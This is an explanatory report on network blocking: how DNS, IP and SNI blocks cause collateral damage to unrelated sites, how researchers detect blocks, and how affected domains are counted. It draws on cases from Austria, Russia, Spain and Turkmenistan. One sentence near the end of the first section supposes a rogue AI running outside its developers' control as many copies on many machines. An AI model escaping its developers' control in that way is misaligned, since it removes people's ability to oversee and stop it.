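# Measuring the collateral damage of network blocking

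## What else goes offline when an address or name is blocked

Network blocking means stopping internet users from reaching a site or service without removing it from the machine that hosts it. Governments, courts and copyright holders use it when the people behind a site are out of reach. An internet provider, usually acting on an order or a legal demand, stops carrying its customers' traffic to certain domain names or IP addresses. Unrelated sites often share an IP address, so a block aimed at one site can cut off many others. This is usually called overblocking, and the resulting loss of service is called collateral damage.

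In late August 2022, copyright holders wanted Austrian internet providers to cut off 14 alleged piracy sites, so the providers blocked 11 IP addresses, the numbers that networks use to deliver traffic to a machine. The addresses belonged to Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN), which serves many customers' sites from its own shared addresses. For two days, thousands of unrelated sites failed to load in Austria, according to Cloudflare's *The unintended consequences of blocking IP addresses* (2022). Cloudflare had no warning and found out when its customers began to complain.

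Accounts differ on who ordered what. Cloudflare wrote of a court order, but RTR, the Austrian telecoms regulator, described demands that a copyright holder had sent to the providers (*Netzneutralitätsbericht 2023*, 2023). RTR added that the providers could lift the blocks quickly because the copyright holder told them not to read the demand as covering those addresses. RTR supervises the providers, so its account is probably the better one. A ruling by the Telekom-Control-Kommission (2023), or TKK, the Austrian commission that decides such cases, suggests how the confusion could arise. It concerned another demand from the same month, in which the copyright holder left the method to the provider but remarked that combining name and address blocks had worked well in practice. The provider complained that the deadline left no time for proper legal advice. It blocked only the name, while other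 providers blocked addresses that August.

### Four places to stop a page visit

Suppose a reader in Vienna opens the page https://shop.example.org/shoes. The browser first sends the name shop.example.org to a DNS resolver, a server that translates names into IP addresses and is usually run by the reader's provider. To block the site, the provider sets its resolver to return a false answer, typically a code meaning that no such name exists. Standard codes for disclosing a block have existed since 2020, such as 15 for "blocked" and 16 for "censored", but few operators use them. The great advantage of a DNS block is that other names on the same machine keep working, but it covers every page under the blocked name, so a site's lawful pages disappear with its unlawful ones. The machine itself also stays reachable, so anyone who uses another resolver or types in the bare IP address can still get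 through.

The collateral damage also depends on who runs the resolver. A provider's resolver serves only that provider's customers, while a public resolver has users all over the world. Cloudflare, which runs a public resolver, points out that the operator of one can't reliably confine a block to one country.

Once the browser has an address, it opens a connection to it. Every packet carries the destination address, and routers use only that address to forward it. A provider that blocks at this stage sets its routers to drop everything bound for the address. The block cuts off every site at that address, along with any mail server or app that depends on it. Providers still like the method because it takes little effort, most network equipment can already do it, and it also blocks visitors who bypass the provider's resolver.

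On an encrypted connection, the browser must next name the site it wants, since the server may hold thousands. It does this in the Server Name Indication (SNI) field of its opening message. Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues note in *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services* that an address could once serve only one encrypted site; SNI removed that limit. The field is normally unencrypted, so equipment along the path can read the name and break off the connection. An SNI block can therefore stop one site without affecting others at the same address, and it works whichever resolver the reader used. But the provider needs equipment that inspects new connections, and the block fails if the browser encrypts the field, which newer software can do. The reader isn't told who cut the connection or why.

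The browser then requests the page itself, /shoes. A block at this step could in principle remove only that page and leave the rest of the shop open. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2021), lists such URL blocks beside DNS and IP blocks. But on an encrypted connection, the provider can't read the page request without breaking the encryption, so for most of today's web, the host name is the most specific thing it can block. The site's owner or its hosting company would have to take down a single page.

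Blocking can also be partial. In June 2025 Russian providers began to slow connections to sites behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare reported in *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* (2025) that only the first 16 kilobytes of any file got through. A test that only checks whether the server responds would count such a site as reachable, even though hardly any of its pages would work.

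### Shared addresses and address ranges

Thousands of sites can share 11 addresses partly because the older address format, IPv4, allows far fewer addresses than there are possible names. An IPv4 address is 32 bits long, so there are only about 4.3 billion of them. Hosting companies therefore put many customers' sites on one server with one address, an arrangement called shared hosting, and the server uses the SNI field to tell which site each visitor wants. A CDN serves its customers' sites from data centres around the world through a common pool of addresses. A single address can therefore represent thousands of servers, and a site's address may differ from place to place or change from one day to the next.

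These shifting addresses make it harder to count blocked sites. If a site has two addresses and the provider blocks only one, some visits succeed and others fail, so the site is partially blocked. It is fully blocked only when all its known addresses are blocked. If a pirate site moves to a new address, the old block no longer affects it but still blocks other sites that share the old address.

A provider can block addresses in bulk, too. The internet is made up of autonomous systems (ASes), each a network under one operator, such as an internet provider or a cloud company, with an identifying number. Each AS announces its addresses to the others in ranges. Engineers write a range as an address followed by a slash and a number, which gives how many leading bits all the addresses in the range have in common. A range marked /n leaves 32 − n bits free to vary, so it holds 2 to the power of 32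 − n addresses:

- a /32 is a single address;
- a /24 holds 2⁸ = 256 addresses;
- a /15 holds 2¹⁷ = 131,072 addresses.

Lowering the number after the slash by one doubles the size of the range. Someone trying to block a target that keeps moving within one company's network may be tempted to block larger and larger ranges, and eventually the whole AS, including all of the company's customers.

Subscribers can share an address, just as websites can. Because IPv4 addresses are scarce, a provider may use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT) to put many subscribers behind one public address. Mobile networks do this often. If a website or mail service blocks that address because one subscriber misbehaved, it also blocks everyone else who uses it. RTR gives the example of email, where a blocklist entry for one shared address can stop the mail of all its subscribers.

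### What to count

In its simplest form, collateral damage is the set of services that fail because of a block but were not its intended targets. Subtracting the number of targets from the number of failed services undercounts it when some targets stay up. Suppose a block aimed at 14 sites takes down 1,000, but 4 of the 14 had already moved elsewhere. Only 10 of the failed sites are targets, so the collateral damage is 990 sites, not the 986 that subtraction would give.

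Arguments about blocking often mix up four measures: addresses blocked, sites affected, people who tried to reach them, and harm done. The number of addresses is the easiest to obtain, since whoever imposes the block has the list, but it is a poor guide to the number of sites. Habib and colleagues found that one address of the website builder Squarespace serves almost 10 million domains, while the company's median address serves three. The number of sites is in turn a poor guide to the number of people affected. Many registered names are parked, with no real site behind them, and a block could cover a million of those without inconveniencing anybody, whereas blocking one hospital's booking page might turn away hundreds of patients in a morning. Harm also depends on what the visitors wanted, how long the block lasted, and whether they could wait or go elsewhere. A shop may lose a sale for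 good or get it two days later. For Austria, Cloudflare gave the number of addresses (11) and a rough figure for sites ("thousands"), but no figure for people or harm.

On 7 August 2023 the Austrian telecoms regulator, TKK, ruled against a block on a single IP address, 190.115.18.20, according to TorrentFreak's *IP Address Blocking Banned After Anti-Piracy Court Order Hit Cloudflare* (2023). TorrentFreak treats this block as part of the Cloudflare case, but it appears to be separate, because providers had lifted the Cloudflare blocks within days and this one had stood for almost a year. TKK found that the block breached the EU's net neutrality rules because it risked overblocking. According to Cullen International's *Austrian telecoms regulator decides against blocking of IP addresses* (2023), TKK's general position is that DNS blocks are usually enough and that providers may not use IP blocks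 against copyright-infringing sites.

A copyright holder appealed against one of that day's rulings, and its arguments appear in a decision of Austria's Federal Administrative Court, BVwG (2023). It argued that nobody had proved that the block on this one address affected any lawful service, and that there was no sign of complaints from third parties or consumers. It added that the pirate portal advertised its bare IP address for direct use, which a DNS block does not prevent. The court declined to suspend TKK's ruling during the appeal.

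TKK was describing a risk that follows from how addresses work, while the copyright holder was describing damage that somebody has observed. They could both be right, since the risk can be real in general even if blocking one particular address did no damage. But the absence of complaints is weak evidence that it did none, because a visitor whose connection fails has no way of knowing that a block caused it, let alone whom to complain to.

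Percentages also cause confusion. Suppose users in a country can reach 1,000,000 sites, 100 of them unlawful. A block cuts off access to all 100 and to 900 lawful neighbouring sites.

- Share of the blocked sites that are innocent: 900 out of 1,000, or 90%.
- Share of the innocent sites that the block takes down: 900 out of 999,900, or about 0.09%.

Opponents of the block will quote the 90%, which is the share of blocked sites that are innocent. Defenders will quote the 0.09%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen innocent site has gone offline. Both figures are correct, because when targets are rare, a block can spare more than 99.9% of innocent sites even though most of the sites it takes offline are innocent.

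Published figures tend to give the share of blocked resources that were collateral damage. The European Information Society Institute, a Slovak non-profit, reviewed Russia's blocking regime in 2017 and found 6,522,629 blocked internet resources, of which it classed 6,335,850, or 97%, as collateral. Cloudflare cites the figure as one of the few attempts to measure the damage at all. It doesn't measure how much of the innocent web Russians had lost, or how many of them had ever wanted to visit any of those 6.3 million resources.

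### After, during or before

Such numbers matter legally in Europe, where a block must be proportionate to its aim. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of the owner of a website that had become unreachable in Russia only because it shared an address with a blocked site. A court or regulator that wants to weigh the damage before allowing a block needs an estimate, because there is no damage yet to observe. Abazagic (2023), RTR's head of net neutrality, recounts in the talk *Netzsperren* that TKK reviewed six proposed blocks in advance in 2019, but Austria's highest administrative court held in 2020 that the law provided no basis for such reviews.

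Cloudflare says there is no good way to identify the other sites at risk, either before a block starts or while it is running. Abazagic calls a conclusive list of the services at an address technically impossible. Cloudflare has an obvious interest in discouraging blocks on its addresses, but both are right on this narrow point, since no one can query every name from every place at every moment.

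Still, a decision rarely requires a complete list. If a provider finds 500 lawful sites that depend entirely on an address, it knows that blocking the address will cut off at least those 500, which may be enough to rule the block out. Much of the missing information also exists, but it is split between the provider, which knows which addresses it is about to block, and the CDN, which knows which customers it serves from them and how much traffic they normally get. In August 2022 nobody combined the two in time. There may be even less time when Spanish providers block addresses during a live football match, or if a government ever has to cut off a rogue AI, meaning a system that runs outside its developers' control, possibly as many copies on many machines.

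## Detecting a block from inside and outside a network

A page that won't load is weak evidence of a block. The site may be down for everyone, the user's connection may be faulty, or the site's operator may refuse visitors from the user's country. Researchers tell these causes apart with a control measurement, in which they repeat the visit from a network they believe is unblocked. If the control visit fails too, the site is probably down. If only the local visit fails, and keeps failing in the same way, a block is the more likely explanation.

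Researchers can test for a block from inside the network, using a volunteer's device or a rented connection. They can also test from outside by sending traffic to machines in the network and inferring from the replies whether something along the way interfered. A CDN can also look for broken connections in its own traffic. Some of these methods cannot detect a block on an IP address.

### A page visit in five steps

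The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI), a non-profit, publishes a free app called OONI Probe, which volunteers run on their own connections. They have contributed more than 3 billion measurements from 30,000 networks since 2012, according to OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* (2026). The app's website test, Web Connectivity, splits an ordinary page visit into steps. OONI's guide to its data gives them in this order:

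1. The app finds out which DNS resolver the device uses, by looking up a special name whose answer reveals the resolver's address.
2. It asks that resolver for the site's IP addresses.
3. It tries to connect to those addresses using TCP, the protocol by which two machines open a connection before they exchange data.
4. If the site is encrypted, it starts a TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption. The device's opening message contains the SNI field, with the site's name.
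5. It requests the page.

A control server on an unfiltered network repeats everything from step 2 onwards, and the software compares the two sets of results. The step where the results start to differ suggests how the block works. On 4 February 2021, a device in Myanmar got the correct addresses for Facebook but timed out when it tried to connect, which suggests an address block. In February 2023, a device in Pakistan connected to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, but the connection broke right after the device sent the message containing the site's name, which suggests equipment that filters on SNI.

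Comparing the pages themselves is harder because many sites serve different pages in different countries. OONI's *Web Connectivity* classifies two responses as different if their status codes (such as 404 for "not found") don't match, or if the page length, header names and title all differ.

OONI labels each result "OK", "anomaly", "confirmed" or "failed", where "failed" means that the test itself didn't work properly. A result is "confirmed" only if it matches a known fingerprint, which can be the text of a block page or an address that censors are known to use, such as 10.10.34.35, which hosts Iran's block page. A router that silently drops packets leaves no such fingerprint, so an address block stays an "anomaly" no matter how many volunteers encounter it. Counting only confirmed blocks therefore leaves out address blocks, which tend to do the most collateral damage.

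Counting every anomaly as a block would be wrong too, since many have other causes, such as dropped home connections and server crashes. CDNs may also give the volunteer and the control server different addresses for the same site, which can look like a false DNS answer. OONI takes some precautions against this but can't rule it out.

A volunteer's DNS resolver can cause the test to miss a local block or report one that doesn't exist locally. If a volunteer uses Google's resolver, the test will miss any DNS block on the local provider's resolver. One volunteer in Australia recorded a "confirmed" block of the BBC because the device was using a Russian resolver. The test therefore identifies the resolver first.

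### Satellite, Quack and Hyperquack

Censored Planet, a project at the University of Michigan, tests for blocking without volunteers. It sends test traffic to machines already online in the network under study, mostly servers and routers. According to its documentation, it tests about 2,000 websites a week from more than 95,000 of these vantage points. *Censored Planet* (Sundara Raman, Shenoy and colleagues, 2020) describes the four techniques the project was built on.

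Satellite tests for false DNS answers. It requests a site's address from thousands of resolvers, in many countries, that accept queries from anyone on the internet, and compares their answers with those of trusted resolvers. A different address is weak evidence of a false answer because CDNs serve the same site from many addresses. Satellite therefore also compares the AS each address belongs to, the page served there, and the server's certificate (the file that proves its right to use a name).

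Martiny, Bin Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the IP Gap*, took a similar approach with stricter checks. They dropped any resolver that gave a wrong answer for any of three harmless domain names they had registered. When a resolver returned an address for a sensitive site, they connected to that address and checked the certificate, and they inferred a block only if the check failed three times. Even so, 0.9% of their tests in the United States came out as blocked. The cause was real filtering by company networks, not national policy. More than half of their American vantage points were in such networks, which often restrict what staff can visit.

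*Quack* (VanderSloot, McDonald and colleagues, 2018) uses echo servers, machines that send back whatever they receive, to detect filters that react to the content of a request. The researchers' computer sends an echo server a message that looks like a web request for a sensitive site. If the message comes back intact, nothing on the path reacted to the site's name. If it repeatedly fails to come back, but harmless messages sent before and after it do, a filter probably reacted to it.

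*Measuring the Deployment of Network Censorship* (2020) introduced Hyperquack, which uses ordinary web servers to detect filtering. It first requests a made-up site from a server and records the response, typically an error. Then it requests a sensitive site that the server doesn't host either. Without a filter the response should look the same, so a block page, a broken connection or a timeout points to interference.

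Hyperquack's requests travel into the country, whereas a resident's requests travel out, so Hyperquack misses filters that inspect only outgoing traffic. Sundara Raman and colleagues treat this as a minor problem, citing studies which suggest that censors find it hard to filter in only one direction. But VanderSloot and colleagues compared echo servers, which send messages back, with servers that accept messages and return nothing, and found that only 4 of 11 censoring countries also filtered incoming traffic. If that is typical, Hyperquack could miss a lot of blocking.

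False alarms are also common. For instance, Cloudflare's servers often check whether a visitor is a bot, and measurement software can misclassify this check as a block page. Between August 2018 and March 2020, Censored Planet made 21.8 billion measurements and initially marked about 1.5 billion as blocked. After grouping similar responses and labelling each group by hand, Sundara Raman and colleagues threw out around 500 million of these, or a third.

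In *ProtoScan* (2025), Wampler, Bin Tanveer and colleagues measured blocking without any servers in the country by sending requests for sensitive sites to unused addresses. Nothing at those addresses can answer, so any reply must come from equipment along the way. Some filters keep blocking harmless requests for a while after a forbidden one, so the method can't reliably show which site triggered the blocking. Most of China also blocked one of the addresses the researchers were scanning from, and their count of blocks dropped sharply. If they hadn't noticed, they might have concluded that China was filtering less.

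None of these outside techniques checks whether people in the network can reach a site's own address, so they would all have missed the Austrian address blocks of August 2022.

### Augur and the packet counter

Augur, the fourth technique, was designed to detect address blocks. Every IPv4 packet carries an identification number, and many machines take it from a single counter that goes up by one with each packet they send. Anyone who gets such a machine to reply twice can work out how many packets it sent in between. Pearce, Ensafi and colleagues, in *Augur* (2017), used this to test the path between a website and a router inside the network, while controlling neither. With an otherwise idle router, it works like this:

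1. The researchers' computer sends the router an unexpected packet. The router rejects it with a reply numbered, say, 6.
2. The computer asks the website to open a connection, but gives the router's address as the sender's.
3. The website replies to the router. The router never asked for a connection, so it sends a rejection, numbered 7.
4. The computer contacts the router again and gets a reply numbered 8.

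If a filter stops the website's reply from reaching the router, the router has nothing to reject in step 3, and the final reply is numbered 7. If the filter stops only the router's rejection on its way out, the website gets no response and resends its reply. The router then sends more rejections, and the counter jumps again a little later.

Real routers also send packets for other reasons, so a single reading is weak evidence. Pearce and colleagues tested every pairing of 2,134 sites with 2,050 routers 47 times over 17 days and applied a statistical test to the results.

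Augur's main weakness is with CDNs, many of which announce the same address from many data centres at once (anycast). The router's rejection may then go to a different data centre from the one the researchers' computer contacted, so the website keeps trying even though nothing is blocked. Pearce and colleagues couldn't test 229 of their sites for blocks on incoming packets, and they had to exclude another 431 from the test for outgoing packets, three-quarters of them on Cloudflare. Augur can still detect incoming blocks on many CDN addresses, but its coverage is least complete for CDNs, where blocking an address affects the most sites.

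Recent data may be scarce too. Censored Planet's timeline of data versions has entries for Satellite and Hyperquack, but none for Augur.

### Certain and probable blocks

The ICLab platform, which began collecting data in late 2016, shows how much detecting a block depends on the standard of proof. It runs its tests mostly through commercial VPNs, which pass a customer's traffic through a server in another country. In *ICLab*, Akhavan Niaki, Cho and colleagues (2019) recorded every packet during about 54 million page tests, which let them look for direct evidence of tampering.

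Some filters inject a forged packet that arrives before the site's own, instead of dropping the site's packets. The genuine packet often arrives too, so the recording contains two different packets for the same position in the data stream. This can also happen without blocking, so ICLab looked for signs of intent to block as well. It counted a case as definite if either packet contained an instruction to close the connection or a known block page.

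Akhavan Niaki and colleagues called a case probable censorship when a connection from the VPN server was refused at the outset but one from the control succeeded. An address block can cause this, but so can a local outage or a site that turns away VPN users. Their manual checks suggested that many, but not all, of these cases were real blocks. If the VPN server and the control got the same error, the researchers assumed the site was down. If the errors differed, or the control timed out, they called the case uncertain and left it out.

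The recordings contained about 19.5 million apparent packet injections, of which 143,225 met the standard for definite censorship and another 15.6 million were rated probable. Including the probable cases could raise a study's total more than a hundredfold. Address blocks, if they appear at all, will mostly be among the probable cases.

Sundara Raman and colleagues used a less strict rule for Censored Planet than ICLab did. They counted all resets (orders to drop a connection at once) and timeouts as real blocks, on the grounds that control measurements had confirmed them. ICLab counts a reset on an open connection only if it conflicts with a genuine packet. If a filter sends a reset and removes the genuine packet, Censored Planet would count a block and ICLab would not. Blocking totals from the two projects therefore aren't comparable, though neither rule is wrong.

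ICLab's DNS rules were similarly cautious. If the local resolver responded that a name didn't exist, ICLab counted a block only if the control servers had consistently resolved the name over a seven-day period. Blocks are harder to identify when the local resolver and the control both return working addresses, but in different ASes. Censors tend to direct requests for many blocked sites to the same few addresses, so ICLab counted a block if the local resolver returned one address for a group of sites whose control addresses were spread over more than 11 ASes. About 1 in 10,000 of the resulting decisions wrongly reported a block, judged against the page tests.

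### How many failures are enough?

OONI declines to give a minimum number of measurements, because the number needed depends on the sites and networks involved. A worked example with invented figures shows how it varies.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 sites on a test list is blocked on a network. Visits to a blocked site fail 95% of the time, because the filter lets a few through. Visits to an unblocked site fail 10% of the time because of ordinary faults. The control visit always succeeds.

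The odds of a block start at 1 to 999. A failed visit is 0.95 ÷ 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely under a block as under an ordinary fault, so each failure multiplies those odds by 9.5.

| Failures in a row | Odds of a block | Probability of a block |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 9.5 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 90 to 999 | 8% |
| 3 | 857 to 999 | 46% |
| 4 | 8,145 to 999 | 89% |
| 5 | 77,378 to 999 | 99% |

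On these assumptions, a block becomes the more likely explanation at the fourth failure. After one failure, a block is still very unlikely, because unblocked sites are so much more common. One round of tests on 2,000 sites would produce about 200 failures from ordinary faults and 2 from blocks.

A successful visit is one-eighteenth as likely under a block as without one (0.05 ÷ 0.90), so a single success after four failures would lower the probability of a block to about 31%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If a court has just ordered blocks and the site shares an address with a target, a researcher might reasonably start at 1 in 10, and then even one failure makes a block slightly more likely than not.

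This arithmetic assumes that the failures are independent. Five failures within a minute may all come from one loose cable, and would then be little more evidence of a block than a single failure. It's better to spread the tests over several devices and times, and to check during each test that other sites load on the same network.

Augur's statistical test also multiplies likelihoods, but it keeps going until the evidence is strong enough either way. Pearce and colleagues set the tolerated rates of false alarms and missed blocks at 1 in 100,000 each, because they were testing millions of pairs. That requires evidence of roughly 100,000 to 1, which would take six failures in a row in the example above.

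Augur usually needs more trials than that, because its signal is noisier. Even when a path is blocked, the router's other traffic makes the counter speed up about half the time. If the counter speeds up 95% of the time on an open path, the expected number of trials is about 14 when there is a block and 23 when there isn't. In practice, Pearce and colleagues reached a decision within 40 trials for more than 90% of their routers.

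Burnett and Feamster's *Encore* (2015) used a simpler rule to detect blocks, testing sites through the browsers of people visiting cooperating web pages. It assumed that at least 70% of visits to an unblocked site succeed, and reported a block if the observed failures had less than a 5% chance under that assumption. Three failures in a row are enough, since 0.3³ is 2.7%. But the rule doesn't account for how rare blocks are. On a network where 30% of visits to unblocked sites fail, about 27 of every 1,000 unblocked sites would fail three times in a row by chance.

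### Coverage, consent and short blocks

Sundara Raman and colleagues compared their own platform with OONI for March 2020:

| | OONI | Censored Planet |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 156 | 221 |
| Networks (ASes) | 1,915 | 9,014 |
| Median networks per country | 4 | 8 |
| Networks still covered a week later | 36% | 96% |

OONI has grown since then, but the difference in continuity probably remains, because volunteers come and go. OONI notes that testing tends to surge when new censorship starts. This helps document the block, but there may be few earlier results to show that the site used to work. Volunteers have a clear advantage in that they test the connections people actually use. Censored Planet relies on servers and routers further inside the network, so it can miss filters close to users, such as those in schools and workplaces.

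Volunteers can agree to take part, but they bear the risk, since the test visits forbidden sites from their own connections. Akhavan Niaki and colleagues judged it too dangerous to recruit anyone in Iran or Syria. Remote testing moves the risk to people who don't know about it. Augur's forged packets make it look as though the router's owner is trying to reach a banned site. Pearce and colleagues judged that they couldn't obtain consent at Augur's scale, so they tried to avoid machines belonging to individuals. Of 22.7 million machines with suitable counters, they kept about 53,000 that appeared to be network equipment. Martiny and colleagues add that asking for consent could increase the danger by making operators knowing participants.

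Censored Planet received about one complaint a month in its first 20 months, and none reported technical or legal harm. This is mildly reassuring, but an operator who got into trouble with the police might never learn that the measurements were the cause, and so might not complain.

Both platforms choose sites largely from lists kept by the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Its global list has around 1,400 sites that people have reported as unavailable or that matter for politics or human rights. Censored Planet adds popular sites, which can reveal more blocking. When Sri Lanka restricted social media after the bombings of April 2019, other monitors reported seven blocked sites. Censored Planet found 22, five of which appeared only on its list of popular sites.

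The choice of list can also change what a country appears to block. ICLab found that pornography was the largest category of blocked pages in Saudi Arabia on a list of globally popular sites, while news was the largest on a list drawn up for that country.

These lists have a more basic problem for measuring collateral damage. They contain sites that somebody might want to block, so a florist's website won't be on them. A test can still reveal the damage indirectly if a listed site shares the florist's IP address.

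Short blocks are easy to miss. Censored Planet runs most of its scans twice a week. If it tests a given site from a given server every 84 hours, a two-day block like Austria's has a 57% chance of coinciding with a test, and a two-hour block has a 2.4% chance. More vantage points improve the odds only if their tests fall at different times. OONI's volunteers can catch more short blocks where there are enough of them. OONI traced blocks during Spanish football matches by sorting results into one-hour windows.

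### What a CDN can see in its own traffic

A CDN can look for blocking in its real visitors' connections, so it doesn't need test visits. Cloudflare records how these connections end. Most close in an orderly way, but some end in a reset or a timeout. Browsers and impatient users cause many of these failures, and so do filters. The stage at which a connection fails can help identify the cause. If a visitor's device opens a connection and then nothing more arrives, a filter may have read the site's name in the next message and dropped that message before it reached Cloudflare.

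Researchers have studied blocking in Turkmenistan from both inside and outside the country's networks. In April 2020, Sundara Raman and colleagues used Augur to test 15 addresses from 34 routers there, and found that every Cloudflare address in the test was blocked from at least 18 of the routers. Most of the interference was in a state-owned network that holds over 90% of the country's public addresses.

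In 2024 the news site turkmen.news reported that Turkmenistan had unblocked more than 3 billion IP addresses, possibly while testing a new firewall. That would be about 70% of all IPv4 addresses. Cloudflare's *Fresh insights from old data* (2025) checked this report against the company's records and found that requests from Turkmenistan had risen noticeably in mid-June 2024.

The share of connections ending in resets or timeouts also rose on 13 June, after Cloudflare's addresses were unblocked. A likely explanation is that an address block stops a visitor's first packet, so Cloudflare has no connection to record. Once visitors could reach its addresses, filters that look at site names could break their connections, and Cloudflare could record the failures.

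The pattern kept changing in July, on different dates in different networks. At the Ashgabat City Telephone Network, failures in which a device opened a connection and then sent nothing almost disappeared on 12 July, while failures after the first data had arrived became more common. At another network, Altyn Asyr, the first kind of failure jumped on 22 July. But requests from Altyn Asyr fell sharply the same day, so the share of failures could have risen because fewer connections succeeded.

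Cloudflare concluded that the data were consistent with a firewall test but didn't prove one. Cloudflare can't confirm the figure of 3 billion from the data either, because it sees only traffic to its own network.

Passive data would be valuable for measuring collateral damage because they cover every customer and can show how many visits a site has lost. But a complete block of an address appears only as missing traffic, which could also result from a power cut or a public holiday. Somebody also has to be monitoring the data, and in the Austrian case Cloudflare's customers noticed the block before Cloudflare did.

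### Networks that nobody tested

When a map of internet censorship shows no blocks in a country, often nobody has looked for them there. Censored Planet detected a rise in blocking in Cameroon in November 2018, but OONI had only 46 successful measurements from the country in the month around it. In Sudan, Censored Planet found social media blocked on 11 April 2019, while OONI's volunteers had tested facebook.com on just one day, 8 April.

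Testing a few networks may miss a block, because providers in the same country often block different things. Sundara Raman and colleagues found fairly uniform blocking in China and Iran but large differences between vantage points in Russia and Italy, where individual providers carry out the blocks. If 5 of a country's 20 providers block a site, a researcher who tests 3 providers at random has a 40% chance of missing the block. The type of network matters too. ICLab's VPN servers sit in commercial data centres, which may face less filtering than homes do, so Akhavan Niaki and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound.

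Researchers also tend to measure where they expect to find blocking. When Censored Planet can't use all the available vantage points, it gives priority to countries that the advocacy group Freedom House rates as less free. This suits studies of repression better than studies of overblocking, which also happens in countries like Austria. In Norway, then ranked first in the world for press freedom, researchers found DNS blocking in 25 networks, each affecting more than 10 of the tested sites. The blocked sites included that of Human Rights Watch, a surprising result worth checking from inside the country.

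Researchers can check each false alarm, but they have no record of the blocks they missed. *Understanding the Practices of Global Censorship* (2022) addresses this by sending all its requests to the researchers' own server, which always returns the same reply, so any other reply must come from something along the route. The method had a false-alarm rate of one in a million and missed no blocks of the kinds it was designed to find. But because the requests never go to the real site's address, the method can't detect blocking of that address.

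A careful report on a block needs three categories: networks where the site failed, networks where it loaded, and networks with too few tests to tell. Leaving out the third makes poorly tested networks look unblocked and can understate the damage.

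## Counting the sites that depend on a blocked address

Researchers who know which addresses a provider has blocked still have to find out which sites used them. Reverse DNS is little help because an address's record, if its owner has set one, usually names only the machine.

Researchers therefore start with domain names. They collect as many as they can, look up the addresses of each one, and check which of those addresses the provider has blocked.

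### From a list of names to a count

The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect a large list of names, N.
2. Look up each name n as close as possible to the time of the block. This gives its set of addresses, A(n).
3. Compare A(n) with B, the set of blocked addresses.
4. Classify the name as fully blocked if all its addresses are in B, and as partially blocked if only some are.
5. Remove T, the set of intended targets.

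In set notation, the collateral damage consists of two groups:

- Full = {n ∈ N \ T : A(n) ≠ ∅ and A(n) ⊆ B}
- Partial = {n ∈ N \ T : A(n) ∩ B ≠ ∅ and A(n) ⊄ B}

N \ T is the set of names that are not targets, ⊆ means "lies entirely within", and ∩ gives the addresses that two sets share. The condition A(n) ≠ ∅ excludes names with no address. Without it, these names would count as fully blocked, because the empty set lies within every set.

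Suppose a provider wants to stop one pirate site. It blocks address p, which the site uses now, and address q, which the site used last week. Five sites use the four addresses p, q, r and s:

| Site | A(n) | Share of addresses in B = {p, q} | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| pirate.example | {p} | all | target, removed |
| bakery.example | {p} | all | fully blocked |
| choir.example | {p, q} | all | fully blocked |
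| dentist.example | {q, r} | half | partially blocked |
| florist.example | {s} | none | unaffected |

The collateral damage is two fully blocked sites and one partially blocked site. Adding up the sites at each blocked address, three at p and two at q, gives five, but only four different sites are involved because the choir is counted twice.

If nobody had tested q, the researchers would think B contained only p, so they would class the choir as partially blocked and miss the dentist. For this reason, OONI warns that some names it classed as partially blocked in Spain may have been fully blocked.

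Removing the targets is harder than the notation suggests. In *90th Minute* (2025), Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues studied Piracy Shield, Italy's platform for blocking illegal sports streams. They first removed every domain name that the platform had ever explicitly blocked, but this left pirate sites that nobody had reported yet, so they opened the remaining sites that still responded and sorted them by hand. OONI's total for Spain still includes the pirate sites, though they can only be a small part of it.

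### Where the names come from

Lists of popular sites are the easiest to get. Cloudflare and the marketing company Majestic each publish a ranking of about a million domain names, and a research list called Tranco combines several such rankings. These lists leave out most small businesses and clubs, and their contents depend on how the compiler measures popularity. In *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade*, Hoang, Niaki and colleagues (2020) avoided one ranking, Umbrella, because it is easy to manipulate and includes many names with no website.

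Zone files are much more complete. The registry that runs an ending such as .com keeps a zone file listing every active name registered under it, and .com alone has about 160 million. Researchers can request these files through a service from ICANN, the body that coordinates the domain name system. But *How to Measure TLS, X.509 Certificates, and Web PKI* (2024) points out that the service doesn't include every ending and that registries don't grant every request. Country endings such as .de fall outside ICANN's rules, and getting their zone files often takes long negotiations and a restrictive contract.

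A zone file also lists registered domains such as example.org but not subdomains such as shop.example.org. Researchers get daily snapshots, sometimes days late, so they miss domains that exist only briefly, according to *DarkDNS* (2024). This is more of a problem for identifying pirate sites than for counting innocent ones, since innocent sites are rarely that short-lived.

Certificate logs fill some of these gaps. The main browsers accept a new certificate only if it appears in public logs, so the logs contain the names of most encrypted sites, including many host names and country-code domains. *This Is a Local Domain* (Sommese, van Rijswijk-Deij and Jonker, 2023) compared the names in these logs and in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with the full zone files of 19 country endings. Together the two sources contained 59% of the registered names, up from 37% in 2018. Coverage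 ranged from 43% for .us to 80% for Estonia's .ee.

The names missing from both sources were less likely to be in use. About 22% had no IPv4 address, compared with 3.5% of the names in both. The logs and the archive therefore probably miss a smaller share of working sites than of registered names. Common Crawl alone is a poor substitute. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) found that three months of Common Crawl's crawls covered only 13.4% of registered .de names.

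Certificate logs can also miss hosts, because a wildcard certificate covers every host under a domain such as example.org without naming any of them. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (2022) notes that the logs contain many wildcard certificates.

A list of names is only useful with their addresses. OpenINTEL, a project at the University of Twente in the Netherlands, has looked up names in bulk since 2015. It sends a fixed set of queries for hundreds of millions of names every 24 hours (Jonker, 2025, *Towards Putting the "Open" in OpenINTEL*). For each domain, it looks up the addresses of the bare domain and its www version, and its mail and name servers, among other records (OpenINTEL slides, 2018). The project covers about 80% of names registered directly under an ending such as .com, but it looks up few host names below them. It also can't freely share its data on closed country zones.

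Researchers who need fresher answers, or answers from a particular country, can run their own lookups with the program ZDNS. They have to supply the domain names themselves, so the results omit any site missing from their list. For Spain, OONI compiled 9.2 million names from popular-site lists, the Citizen Lab's test lists and certificate logs, and looked up each one four times a day.

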